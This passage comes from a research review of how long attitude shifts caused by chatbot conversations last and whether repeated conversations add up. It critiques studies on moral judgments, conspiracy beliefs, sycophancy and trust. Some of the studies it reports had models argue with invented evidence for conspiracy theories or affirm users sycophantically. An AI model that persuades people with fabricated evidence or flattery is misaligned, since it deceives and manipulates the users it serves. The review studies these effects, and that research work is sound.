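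The researchers calculated how far ratings had moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, as a proportion of the original rating. This index nearly doubled, from 0.087 right after the persuasive chats to 0.158 two weeks later. It also rose after the neutral chats, from −0.020 to 0.030, so about 70% of the apparent growth occurred without any persuasion. The gap between persuasive and neutral chats grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

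The growth disappears in the cases where the chatbot argued for leniency. The table shows the average ratings given by the 47 people who returned, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

| | Before the chat | Minutes after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Fall beyond that in the neutral condition | – | 0.47 | 0.47 |

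Ratings fell by another 0.17 points in both conditions over the two weeks, so the effect of the argument stayed the same.

Where the chatbot argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67 two weeks later, while ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed. Only 26 people had rated a wrong low enough to be in this group. The later rise could also reflect regression to the mean. People who answer again after five minutes probably remember their first rating and stay close to it. Two weeks later they are more likely to judge afresh, so a rating that was too low by chance would rise further. Teng and colleagues report that extra analyses ruled out regression to the mean, but such analyses can easily miss a modest effect in a sample this small.

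The same conversations had a less lasting effect on participants' views about punishment. Right after the chats, their ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved had also moved in the chatbot's direction, but two weeks later the difference from the neutral chats was no longer detectable. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment.

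*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger experiment with two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most overall well-being. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

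In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the act would do too little good to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. This makes it possible to estimate two separate tendencies from a person's answers, using a method called process dissociation:

U = share of harmful acts rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict

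D = share rejected when they conflict / (1 − U)

U is the utilitarian tendency and D is the deontological one. If someone rejects nine of the ten acts on which the theories agree and five of the ten on which they conflict, U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If a conversation then leads them to reject only three of the second ten, U rises to 0.6 and D falls to 0.75. One changed answer moves U by 0.1, so each person's score is imprecise.

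Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D than those who had talked to the utilitarian one. Two weeks later the gap was 0.53, or 59% of its original size. The gap in U fell from 0.98 to 0.73, or 74% of its original size.

Lyu and colleagues concluded that durability may depend on the type of moral principle, because the decline was statistically significant for D (p = 0.017) but not for U (p = 0.116). This comparison does not support that conclusion, because two declines can be almost the same size even when only one is significant. The test results imply declines of about 0.32 (D) and 0.20 (U) standard deviations of people's individual changes. The difference of 0.12 is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.18, so chance could easily explain it.

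Other features of the experiment make the retention figures hard to interpret. It had no neutral control group, so each gap combines the effects of two models that argued in different directions. Participants gave their first post-chat judgment of each dilemma right after discussing it, when some may just have followed the model's advice. This would inflate the immediate effect and make the later decay look larger. The researchers also excluded 34 of their 160 recruits, who had missed at least one of the three sessions.

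A second experiment with 274 people did include a control group, which judged the dilemmas without a model. The deontological model again raised D, and the increase was associated with less support for a range of new policies, including compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. The researchers measured everything in one session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect on policy views lasts.

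### Humility and warmth

The experiment on intellectual humility found no detectable decay after 14 days, but the interval around its estimate included a loss of almost half. The result is therefore consistent with complete persistence, but also with the decay that Lyu and colleagues found for deontological judgments.

Gains in warmth towards political opponents faded much faster. When Democrats talked to a chatbot that played a typical Republican, the increase in their warmth towards Republicans fell from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.05 within a week. With 924 people at follow-up, sampling error is about 0.13 standard deviations either way, so it is unlikely that much more than 40% of the increase remained.

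### Does the kind of attitude explain the difference?

These experiments measured retention after different delays, so their figures are not directly comparable. The power curve that fits the two British studies of policy views gives a rough idea of how much of a political shift would remain at each delay. The curve is based on only two points, so small differences from it mean little.

The table also includes an experiment on immigration that Costello (2025) described in social media posts. The conversations reduced prejudice against immigrants by 0.13 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15. After five weeks, 30 to 40% of these shifts remained.

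| What changed | Study | Delay | Retention | Approximate range | Political curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues, 2024 | 2 months | 100% | 86–114% | 29% |
| Views on immigration | Costello | 5 weeks | 30–40% | – | 38% |
| Judgments of immorality | Teng and colleagues | 2 weeks | 120% | 0 to over 200% | 57% |
| Deontological tendency | Lyu and colleagues | 2 weeks | 59% | 19–99% | 57% |
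| Utilitarian tendency | Lyu and colleagues | 2 weeks | 74% | 38–111% | 57% |
| Intellectual humility | Intellectual humility experiment | 2 weeks | 100% | 52–148% | 57% |
| Warmth towards Republicans | Cross-partisan experiment | 1 week | 11% | 0–40% | 77% |

(The ranges treat the immediate effect as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.)

Changes in moral judgments and intellectual humility do not clearly last longer than changes in political attitudes. Their retention figures look high mainly because the follow-ups came after only two weeks, when more than half of a political shift would probably also remain. The samples are also too small to distinguish 57% retention from 100%.

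Only conspiracy beliefs and partisan warmth clearly depart from the curve, in opposite directions. Differences in follow-up time cannot explain this, because decay was smallest in the conspiracy study, which had the longest follow-up, and largest in the warmth study, which had a follow-up of only a week. Small samples are also unlikely to explain it, since the intervals around both estimates are narrow enough to exclude the curve.

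But the two experiments differed in more than the kind of attitude they measured. In the conspiracy study, the model argued directly against a specific claim and answered each person's own evidence. In the warmth study, the chatbot expressed Republican views without trying to persuade anyone. The conspiracy study included only people who already believed the claim, and its model pushed everyone in the same direction. It also asked about one sentence based on the participant's own words, whereas the warmth study asked about a large and varied group of people. The choice of measure alone can change the result considerably. In the study of college costs for undocumented immigrants, retention among the same participants ranged from 37% to 57% depending on which of their answers the researchers used.

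The immigration experiment is a closer comparison, because Costello worked on both studies and both tried to persuade people through conversation. After five weeks, 30 to 40% of the shift on immigration remained, compared with about 100% of the shift on conspiracy theories after two months. This is the best evidence that beliefs about facts outlast political attitudes. But the immigration follow-up took place in the last month of the 2024 presidential campaign, which may have made the shift fade faster than usual. The immediate effect was also much smaller for immigration (about 0.14 standard deviations) than for conspiracy beliefs (about 1.15).

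The kind of attitude may therefore predict how long a shift lasts, but these experiments also differed in starting beliefs, measures and conversation style, so they cannot isolate its effect. The evidence that changes in factual beliefs last longer comes largely from the 529 people who answered one survey two months after talking to GPT-4 Turbo. A better test would randomly assign people to discuss a factual claim, a policy or a moral case with the same model, then measure all three kinds of attitude on the same scale after the same delays.

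## Why do some shifts last and others fade?

Psychologists were studying why persuasion lasts or fades long before chatbots existed, and they have four main explanations. A change of opinion may last because the person thought carefully about the arguments, or because they still remember them. It may even grow if they forget a reason to distrust the source. It may fade because someone else argues the opposite. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions, which a few experiments with language models help to test.

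### Careful thought

Petty and Cacioppo set out the best-known theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). When people are both motivated and able, they elaborate, which means they think carefully about the merits of an issue, for example by comparing an argument with what they already know. Otherwise they rely on simple cues, such as whether they like the speaker. The theory predicts that new opinions last longer, guide behaviour better and resist later counterarguments better when they come from careful thought than when they come from a cue.

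Petty and Cacioppo give several reasons. To judge an argument, people have to recall what they already believe about the subject. Doing this repeatedly ties the new opinion to those beliefs and makes it easier to retrieve. People who know they have thought something through may also be more confident in their conclusion. The prediction assumes that both groups received the same message and changed their minds by the same amount.

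*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) reported an early test. Students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for an unwelcome proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. The number of arguments swayed students who expected to discuss the proposal later, while the administrator's likability swayed those who expected to discuss something else. About ten days later, an interviewer phoned the students, supposedly for a campus opinion survey. Opinion changes based on the arguments had lasted better than those based on liking the administrator.

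Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 1992 study by Haugtvedt and Petty that linked lasting attitude change to need for cognition (the inclination to think hard). Chong and Druckman's experiment on urban growth found the same link.

### Long messages and little time to object

Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI and human persuaders offers a test of this theory. The AI models sent long replies in under a second. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to send much shorter ones, which gave the other person time to think of objections. Under this theory, the AI's effect should have faded faster, but five to ten months later, 14% of it remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect.

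This is only weak evidence against the theory, because so little of either effect remained. The study's confidence intervals are consistent with true remainders of 2.5 points for the AI and 1.6 points for the humans, and with the gap of 0.9 points between them. Since the AI's effect began at 12.9 points and the humans' at 7.3, retention would then be 19% for the AI and 22% for the humans, as the theory predicts. A large difference in that direction is unlikely, however, because even at the limits of the intervals, the humans' effect would have kept only about 1.4 times the share that the AI's kept.

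The follow-up also came late. If 30% of the AI's effect and 50% of the humans' effect had remained after one month, the theory would have been right, but both effects could still have been close to zero by the tenth month. A survey after a few weeks would have been a better test.

It is also unclear whether the long messages reduced careful thought. When the researchers limited the models to human message lengths and speeds, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, so the longer messages may have given people more to think about. On the other hand, participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). This suggests they did little checking, although someone can think hard about a false claim without knowing it is false.

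Even the effect of making more claims fits both explanations. Petty and Cacioppo describe how the length of an advertisement's list of reasons might by itself impress people who don't care about the product. But in Chaiken's experiment, extra arguments persuaded the students who had a reason to pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot show why making more claims persuades more. Comparing how much of the effect lasts for the limited and unlimited versions would be more informative than comparing AI with humans, since both versions used the same models and strategy.

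### Four styles of argument over eighteen weeks

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for longer than most chatbot studies do. Sheen reasoned that attitude changes should last when a conversation makes people put their views into words and respond to objections.

In the first of two experiments, American online workers rated their attitude to a legal market in kidneys on a nine-point scale. A control group then wrote a paragraph about their own view. The others chatted for about four minutes with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which argued for legalisation in a utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative style.

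The table shows how far the average attitude had moved since before the chat, in standard deviations of people's individual changes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | Minutes after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 632 | 499 | 449 | 350 |
| Narrative | 0.52* | 0.34* | 0.22* | 0.24 |
| Utilitarian | 0.47* | 0.37* | 0.19 | 0.25 |
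| Deontological | 0.28* | 0.27* | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23* | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

(The 0.52 is calculated from the result of the significance test.)

Sheen concluded that only narrative arguments were still effective at seven weeks. At eighteen weeks, no style had a significant effect on its own, but the four styles combined did. People who had talked to the chatbot gave an average rating of 4.27, up from 3.95 before the chat.

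The experiment was far too small to show that the effects of stories last longer. At seven weeks, each style had only about 90 participants, and the narrative effect (0.22) was hardly larger than the utilitarian one (0.19). If all four styles had the same true effect of 0.18, their average, each would have had about a 40% chance of reaching significance, and exactly one would have reached it about a third of the time. The largest gap, between narrative and deontological arguments, was 0.08, and an experiment would need about 2,450 people per style to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. A direct test found no sign that the change from before the chat to seven weeks later differed between conditions (p = 0.77). Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments are much better evidence that stories can have lasting effects.

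The tests behind the table also compare each group with its own starting point, which Bland and Altman warned against. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the chatbot were 0.42 standard deviations more favourable right after the chat, 0.26 after a week and 0.14 after seven weeks. About a third of the effect remained at seven weeks, close to the 32% that the power curve for British policy views gives for that delay. But the interval around the seven-week estimate runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the experiment doesn't establish that any of the effect lasted that long. At eighteen weeks the difference from the control group was again not significant (p = 0.15).

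The experiment also cannot show that conversation makes persuasion last, because no group read the same arguments without a chat. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing a chatbot with a video. The video kept as large a share of its effect as the chatbot did, so replying to the persuader did not visibly help the effect last.

### Remembering the arguments or the chat

Another explanation is that a change of opinion lasts as long as people can recall the reasons for it. If so, the people who best remember a chatbot's arguments should show the most lasting change. Chaiken made a similar assumption, that a new opinion persists to the extent that the person has thoughts that support it.

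Sheen's second experiment tested this with GPT-4o, a newer model, on the topics of kidney markets and free trade. The chatbot explained either why supporters of the participant's own party favoured the policy or why supporters of the other party opposed it. Of 867 participants, 678 returned a week later for the only follow-up. They rated how vividly they remembered the first session and wrote down a specific argument from it. Sheen's team then coded how well each answer reflected the conversation.

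People with more vivid memories had changed their attitudes more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so vividness accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Memory accuracy had no detectable relationship with attitude change (r = −0.01).

The finding about vividness doesn't show that vivid memories make shifts fade more slowly. Sheen correlated vividness with the total change since before the chat, so people with vivid memories may have shifted more initially. Changing their minds could also have made the conversation more memorable.

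The finding about accuracy is only weak evidence against the idea that people need to remember the arguments. A single written answer of 10 to 50 words is a crude measure of memory and could miss a real relationship. Petty and Cacioppo also tie lasting change to the thoughts people generate themselves, and someone could forget the chatbot's argument but remember their own reaction to it. Chaiken had students list their thoughts right after reading. A chatbot study could do the same, then test whether people who still remember those thoughts weeks later have kept more of their new opinion.

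The experiment also gives some evidence on whether attitudes towards familiar subjects are harder to change. Sheen expected people to shift less on free trade than on kidney markets, since they were likely to have thought about free trade before. But attitudes on both subjects initially shifted by 0.27 standard deviations, and a week later the shifts were 0.25 for free trade and 0.23 for kidney markets. These small declines understate how much of the persuasive effect had faded, because the control group had also become slightly more favourable by then. The chatbot's advantage over the control group had fallen from 0.36 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

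### Forgetting the source

Forgetting can also strengthen persuasion. During the Second World War, psychologists showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The film's effect was larger after nine weeks. The psychologists called this the sleeper effect and suggested that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because they distrusted its source, but later remembered the message and forgot where it came from.

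Later experiments found that people could still name the distrusted source weeks afterwards, so researchers proposed that people remember the source but stop connecting it with the message. Another suggestion is that the reason for distrust loses influence faster than the message does.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of results. On average, messages that people had a reason to distrust did not gain influence over time. Agreement with them rose by 0.08 standard deviations, but it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message. Distrusted messages did gain influence (0.25) when people were able and motivated to think about the arguments and learned the reason for distrust after the message. Messages from credible sources lost influence (−0.21).

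A chatbot could in principle produce a sleeper effect among people who distrust AI, but two conditions are usually missing. Distrust must at first make the message less persuasive, but research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite suggests that labelling messages as AI-generated does not do this. People must also learn the reason for distrust after the message, but most users know from the start that they are talking to an AI.

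Trust in a chatbot may affect how long its influence lasts more than distrust does. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, models argued for or against conspiracy theories, and people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. If they were persuaded partly because they trusted the source, that part of the effect could fade as they forget where they heard the argument.

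### Arguments from the other side

A shift may also fade partly because people hear opposing messages in ordinary life. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, the most recent message usually had the most influence when the messages came days or weeks apart.

Costello and colleagues tested how well a new belief withstands correction. Participants first talked to a model that was allowed to invent evidence and argued for a conspiracy theory. They then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one.

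In one chat, a participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction. The table shows the average changes in the first two experiments, in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Model that promoted the theory | Rise after the chat | Fall after the correction | Final belief compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
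| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 19.2 | 5.8 lower |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.4 | 3.2 lower |

(The columns do not add up exactly because the rise is adjusted for initial belief.)

In a later experiment with newer models, the standard version of Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points. The researchers again used the older GPT-4o for the corrections, which reversed the effect of conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory but not of those that argued against one. A later conversation therefore doesn't always undo the effect of an earlier one, and it may matter whether it exposes important falsehoods in the earlier one.

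According to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, beliefs that people form through careful thought should resist attack. The quick reversal could mean that participants had not thought carefully about the case for the conspiracy. But they also learned from the correction that much of the evidence was false, which should change even a careful thinker's mind.

No one knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted without a correction, because everyone a model tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received one within minutes. Whether the correction's effect lasts is also unknown. The correction came after the message, and participants had a reason to think about the arguments because they had chosen the theory themselves. Kumkale and Albarracín found that distrusted messages regained influence under these conditions, so some people might later remember the invented evidence and forget the rebuttal.

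If opposing arguments cause much of the decay, how long a shift lasts depends partly on what people hear after the conversation. This could help explain why the drop in conspiracy beliefs outlasted the shift on immigration, since the immigration follow-up came during a presidential campaign. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning some participants to hear the opposing case between the chat and the follow-up.

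## Do repeated conversations add up?

Most persuasion experiments test a single conversation, but someone who uses a chatbot every day may return to the same subject many times. A simple calculation suggests monthly conversations would add up to less than twice the effect of the first one, while more frequent conversations could add up to far more. There is not yet enough evidence to confirm this, because few researchers have assigned people to repeated conversations, and most who did measured how people felt about the AI instead of whether their opinion on an issue kept shifting.

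### A simple calculation

Suppose that each conversation adds b points to the persuasive effect, and that a share r of the existing effect survives until the next one. Right after the n-th conversation, the effect is the full b from the newest conversation plus whatever remains of the earlier ones:

effect = b + br + br² + … + br^(n−1) = b(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations moved opinion by roughly 10 points, and about 40% of that remained a month later, so b = 10 and r = 0.4 are realistic values for monthly conversations. With these values, the first conversation moves opinion by 10 points. A month later 4 points remain, and the second conversation raises the effect to 14. After another month 5.6 points remain, and the third conversation raises the effect to 15.6.

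The increases keep shrinking, and the effect levels off at b/(1 − r), or 16.7 points. At that level, 10 points fade between conversations, so each conversation only replaces what has faded.

These figures are peaks. Once the peaks level off, the effect still falls from 16.7 to 6.7 points between conversations. A survey taken after a year of monthly conversations could therefore measure a large effect or a modest one, depending on how recent the last conversation was.

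Conversations that are closer together leave less time for decay, which raises r and the limit. The table assumes exponential decay.

| Time between conversations | Share that survives (r) | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.40 | 16.7 points |
| Half a month | 0.63 | 27 points |
| 1 week | 0.81 | 52 points |
| 1 day | 0.97 | 332 points |

Someone who starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 can rise by at most 50 points, so the last two limits are impossible for that person. Frequent conversations can't each keep adding 10 points.

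### Relaxing the assumptions

One way to account for the ceiling is to assume that each conversation covers a fixed share of the remaining distance to the top of the scale. A first conversation that moves someone from 50 to 60 covers a fifth of that distance. If every later conversation also covers a fifth of the remaining distance, the limit falls only slightly for monthly conversations, from 16.7 to 14.7 points, but steeply for daily ones, from 332 to about 45.

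Arguments may also lose force when people hear them again. Suppose that each monthly conversation adds 20% less than the one before, and that 40% of the accumulated effect remains a month later. The effect after each of the first four conversations would be 10, 12, 11.2 and 9.6 points, so it would peak after the second and then decline even though the conversations continued.

People may also grow wary, for instance if they notice that a chatbot always argues for the same side. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a 2026 experiment, gives an idea of how much this could matter. Before the chat, one group saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. On each of the 60 British policy issues in the study, the chatbot persuaded this group less than a group that saw no card, by at least 2 points. (The statistical method pulls the estimates for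 different issues towards one another, which makes such uniform results more likely.) But the card told people at once what they might otherwise take weeks to work out, or never work out.

Growing trust would instead make each conversation more persuasive than the last. If each effect were 10% larger than the one before, the first three conversations would shift attitudes by 10, 11 and 12.1 points, and the shifts would keep growing until attitudes reached the top of the scale.

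The formula also assumes that every effect eventually fades completely. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. If that part never fades, each conversation permanently adds 1.4 points. The power curve that fits the two British studies gives a similar result. The table shows the effect in points right after the last of a series of monthly conversations, ignoring the ceiling.

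| Number of conversations | Simple formula | 14% never fades | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 16.9 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 20.7 | 23.5 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 29.1 | 32.7 |
| 24 | 16.7 | 45.9 | 46.2 |

After three conversations the columns differ by only 1.3 points, so a short experiment could hardly distinguish them. After a year they differ by up to 16 points. The lasting effect of each conversation is also very uncertain. It might be 0.3 points or 2.6, because the interval around the ten-month result is wide. Small lasting effects can still matter, as they did in Hill and colleagues' simulated presidential campaign.

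### Repeated conversations on one topic

*Talk2AI* is the largest experiment with repeated conversations on a single topic. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analysed its 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults. Each participant had four weekly conversations with a model, and both sent ten messages per conversation. After every conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

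People's convictions stayed close to where they started. Ratings typically changed by about 10 points out of 100 in either direction from one week to the next, and people who were highly convinced at the start rarely became much less convinced. Carrillo and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, where people hold on to their first position even after repeated exposure to AI arguments.

The result is weak evidence on whether persuasion accumulates, because nobody told the models to persuade people of anything in particular. According to *Talk2AI*, the models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, and after that to reply in about 100 words and "never allow the user to change the subject". A model could criticize the reasoning of both a supporter and an opponent of stricter climate policy, which would push them in opposite directions. The website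 also showed participants cards that encouraged them to challenge the model, for example by asking whether it was sure.

The experiment had no control group that went without AI conversations, and participants did not rate their conviction before the first conversation. Ratings that stayed level over four weeks could therefore mean either that the conversations had no effect or that the first one weakened people's convictions and the next three kept them weaker.

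The wording of the main question causes another problem. Participants began each conversation by writing at least 50 words about their view, then rated how convinced they were of their "initial arguments". Someone who changed their mind in the first week could write down the new view in the second week and report being fully convinced of it.

The main test of stability would also miss a slow change. Carrillo and colleagues sorted the ratings into five bands, one of which covers everything between 60 and 90, and checked whether people stayed in the same band more often than they would if their later ratings came in random order. Someone who slid from 85 to 65 would count as stable. The result would be the same if everyone lost a few points a week, because people who started high would still be higher than the rest.

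The final sample includes only the 29% of the 2,644 registrants who completed all four conversations and passed the quality checks. People who disliked having their reasoning criticised may well have dropped out.

In *Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024), 242 people in the Netherlands got recipe suggestions from a scripted assistant over 15 weekdays. On days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a drink from the same little-known lemonade brand. The average attitude to the brand, on a seven-point scale, was 4.55 after the first recommendation, 4.76 after the second and 4.91 after the third.

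The rise in ratings looks like accumulation that is starting to level off, but every participant received all three recommendations, so it could also come from seeing the brand's name in each survey. Participants also rated two drinks brands that the assistant never mentioned, which could have served as a comparison, but the analysis uses only the ratings of the recommended brand.

Repeated conversations might also add up by making people better at judging new claims. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, with 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, and GPT-4o then argued for the correct answer. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average while they had the model's help. But they were not significantly more accurate at the start of later sessions than at the start of the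 first, and when they judged new items alone after the conversations, they did 15.3% worse in week four than in week zero.

The gains therefore seem to have been limited to the items people discussed. The decline is harder to interpret because everyone used the AI and the news items changed between sessions. Boredom or harder items could have caused it.

None of these studies randomly varied how many persuasive conversations people had on one issue. A direct test could give everyone three monthly conversations with the same model. The model would argue for a policy in all three conversations with one group, but only in the third with the other group, after two neutral ones. Everyone would rate the policy right after the third conversation.

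If effects accumulate as in the simple formula, the first group should end up 5.6 points more favourable. If a new conversation only restores the effect of the last one, the groups should be equal. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would need about 310 people in each group to finish for an 80% chance of detecting the 5.6-point difference.

### Views of AI and of other people

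Longer experiments have mostly studied how people come to see the AI and whether it changes how they see friends and family. Some of the reported results are differences between groups randomly assigned to different versions of an AI, while others are changes that appear in every group. Changes in every group may come from using AI, but they could also come from answering the same questions again or from knowing the study is about to end.

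Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to one of four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with an AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. One group had a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, one had a neutral AI, and one had an AI that challenged them. The fourth group had no AI.

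Participants with the sycophantic AI still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than among those with the neutral AI. They were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in preference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks, which suggests that participants were responding quickly to the AI's style more than changing gradually over repeated conversations.

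People in both the sycophantic and neutral groups felt more understood by the AI over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier sessions. This feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. How certain people felt about their own views and how good they felt after a session stayed level or fell slightly.

Giving a model memory of the user made surprisingly little difference in *Tailored to you*, a five-day Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Each day, 992 people asked a model for relationship advice. One version of the model received summaries of previous conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third received no personal information.

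In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness rose no faster with the personalised versions. In the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions, but this difference later narrowed for the version with the questionnaire profile. The amount of personal information people revealed grew faster with the version that used memory summaries, which could matter for persuasion.

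People can become more attached to a language model without enjoying it more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to create versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional matters or British policy.

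At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0 to 100 scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased in all groups, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week of the study, so it may reflect that participants were about to lose access more than the number of conversations they had.

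The researchers also ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later. They compared one conversation with a month of conversations, but only for their effects on attachment and views of AI. Research on persuasion needs the same kind of comparison.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI on a study in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. At the start, 25.4% of the 981 participants in the analysis said they would choose AI to talk to about personal issues, and at the end 31.9% did. The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

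Because everyone used AI, the overall rise cannot show the effect of a month of AI use, but comparing the topic groups is more informative. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 pp among people told to discuss personal topics and by 9.5 pp among those who could discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 pp among those assigned non-personal topics. The topics people discussed therefore mattered, since daily use alone did not change whom they wanted to confide in.

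Even in this comparison, the groups differed before the first conversation, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group chose AI. Random assignment rarely produces a gap this large between groups of several hundred people. The analysis includes only about half of those who completed the first survey, so drop-out and exclusions may have left the personal group with more people who were comfortable confiding in AI. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found a large difference, but the people who stayed in each group may also have differed in how easily their preferences changed.

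The table separates the effects of the assigned version or topic from changes across the groups.

| Study | Length | Difference between assigned groups | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | Preference for friends and family as advisers 0.37 points weaker with sycophantic than neutral AI | Feeling understood by the AI rose slightly with both |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | No detectable effect of personalisation on closeness | Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session |
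| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Sadness when conversations ended 6.0 points higher with warm than cold versions | Sadness rose by 1.9 points per week |
| Shi and colleagues | 28 days | Choice of AI for personal issues rose by 11.6 pp with personal topics and fell by 1.2 pp with non-personal ones | Rose by 6.5 pp on average |

### Could growing trust strengthen later persuasion?

These changes could make later persuasion stronger, although none of them is itself a change of opinion on a disputed issue. Ischen and colleagues argue that people who trust an assistant are less critical when it tries to persuade them. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also treats trust as the basis of both persuasion and reliance on AI advice. Someone who feels close to an assistant may tell it more about their worries and reasons, which gives it more information to use in persuading them. They may also talk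 to it more often, which in the simple formula would raise r and the limit even if no single conversation became more persuasive.

What people reveal about themselves may matter less than expected. Akbulut and colleagues point out that in the 2025 British experiments, tailoring arguments to people's demographic details or initial attitudes had only a small effect on persuasion. But people might tell an assistant much more than that over several months.

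Evidence that people who trust AI are easier to persuade is mixed. Carrillo and colleagues found that trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much people said a conversation had changed their opinion. But people who trust AI may give it more credit for changes in their thinking. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested whether a lesson about how models work protects people from persuasion, and found that trust in AI did not significantly predict how far people were persuaded (p = 0.62). In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, prior trust in AI advice also did not change the main effects.

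A better test changes the relationship and then measures persuasion. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) did this within a single session on eating habits. One chatbot tried to persuade participants, while a second either came to agree with it or kept disagreeing. When the second chatbot came to agree, an icebreaker conversation with it beforehand increased participants' attitude change by 0.43 scale points. When it kept disagreeing after an icebreaker, their attitudes changed less than they did with no second chatbot. Rapport with a companion chatbot can therefore strengthen resistance as well as persuasion, depending on whether the companion comes to agree, but the study did not vary rapport with the persuader.

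Trust may also depend on whether the assistant has been right before. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people agreed 90% of the time with models that had a helpful record and 55% of the time with models that had a mixed one. Yet models were not significantly more persuasive on the final question than on the first. People seem to have trusted them from the start, which left more room for trust to fall after a bad record than to rise after a good one.

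Only Ischen and colleagues followed trust and persuasion together over several weeks. Trust in the recipe assistant barely rose, from 4.76 to 4.81 on a seven-point scale, so growing trust can't explain why attitudes to the lemonade improved. The researchers also tested whether people who trusted the assistant more than usual for them in one survey liked the brand more than usual in the next. This was true between the second and third surveys but not between the first and second, and trust did not predict later willingness to buy the drink in either interval. The evidence that trust strengthens later persuasion is weak, because only one of these four links was significant and trust was not randomly assigned.

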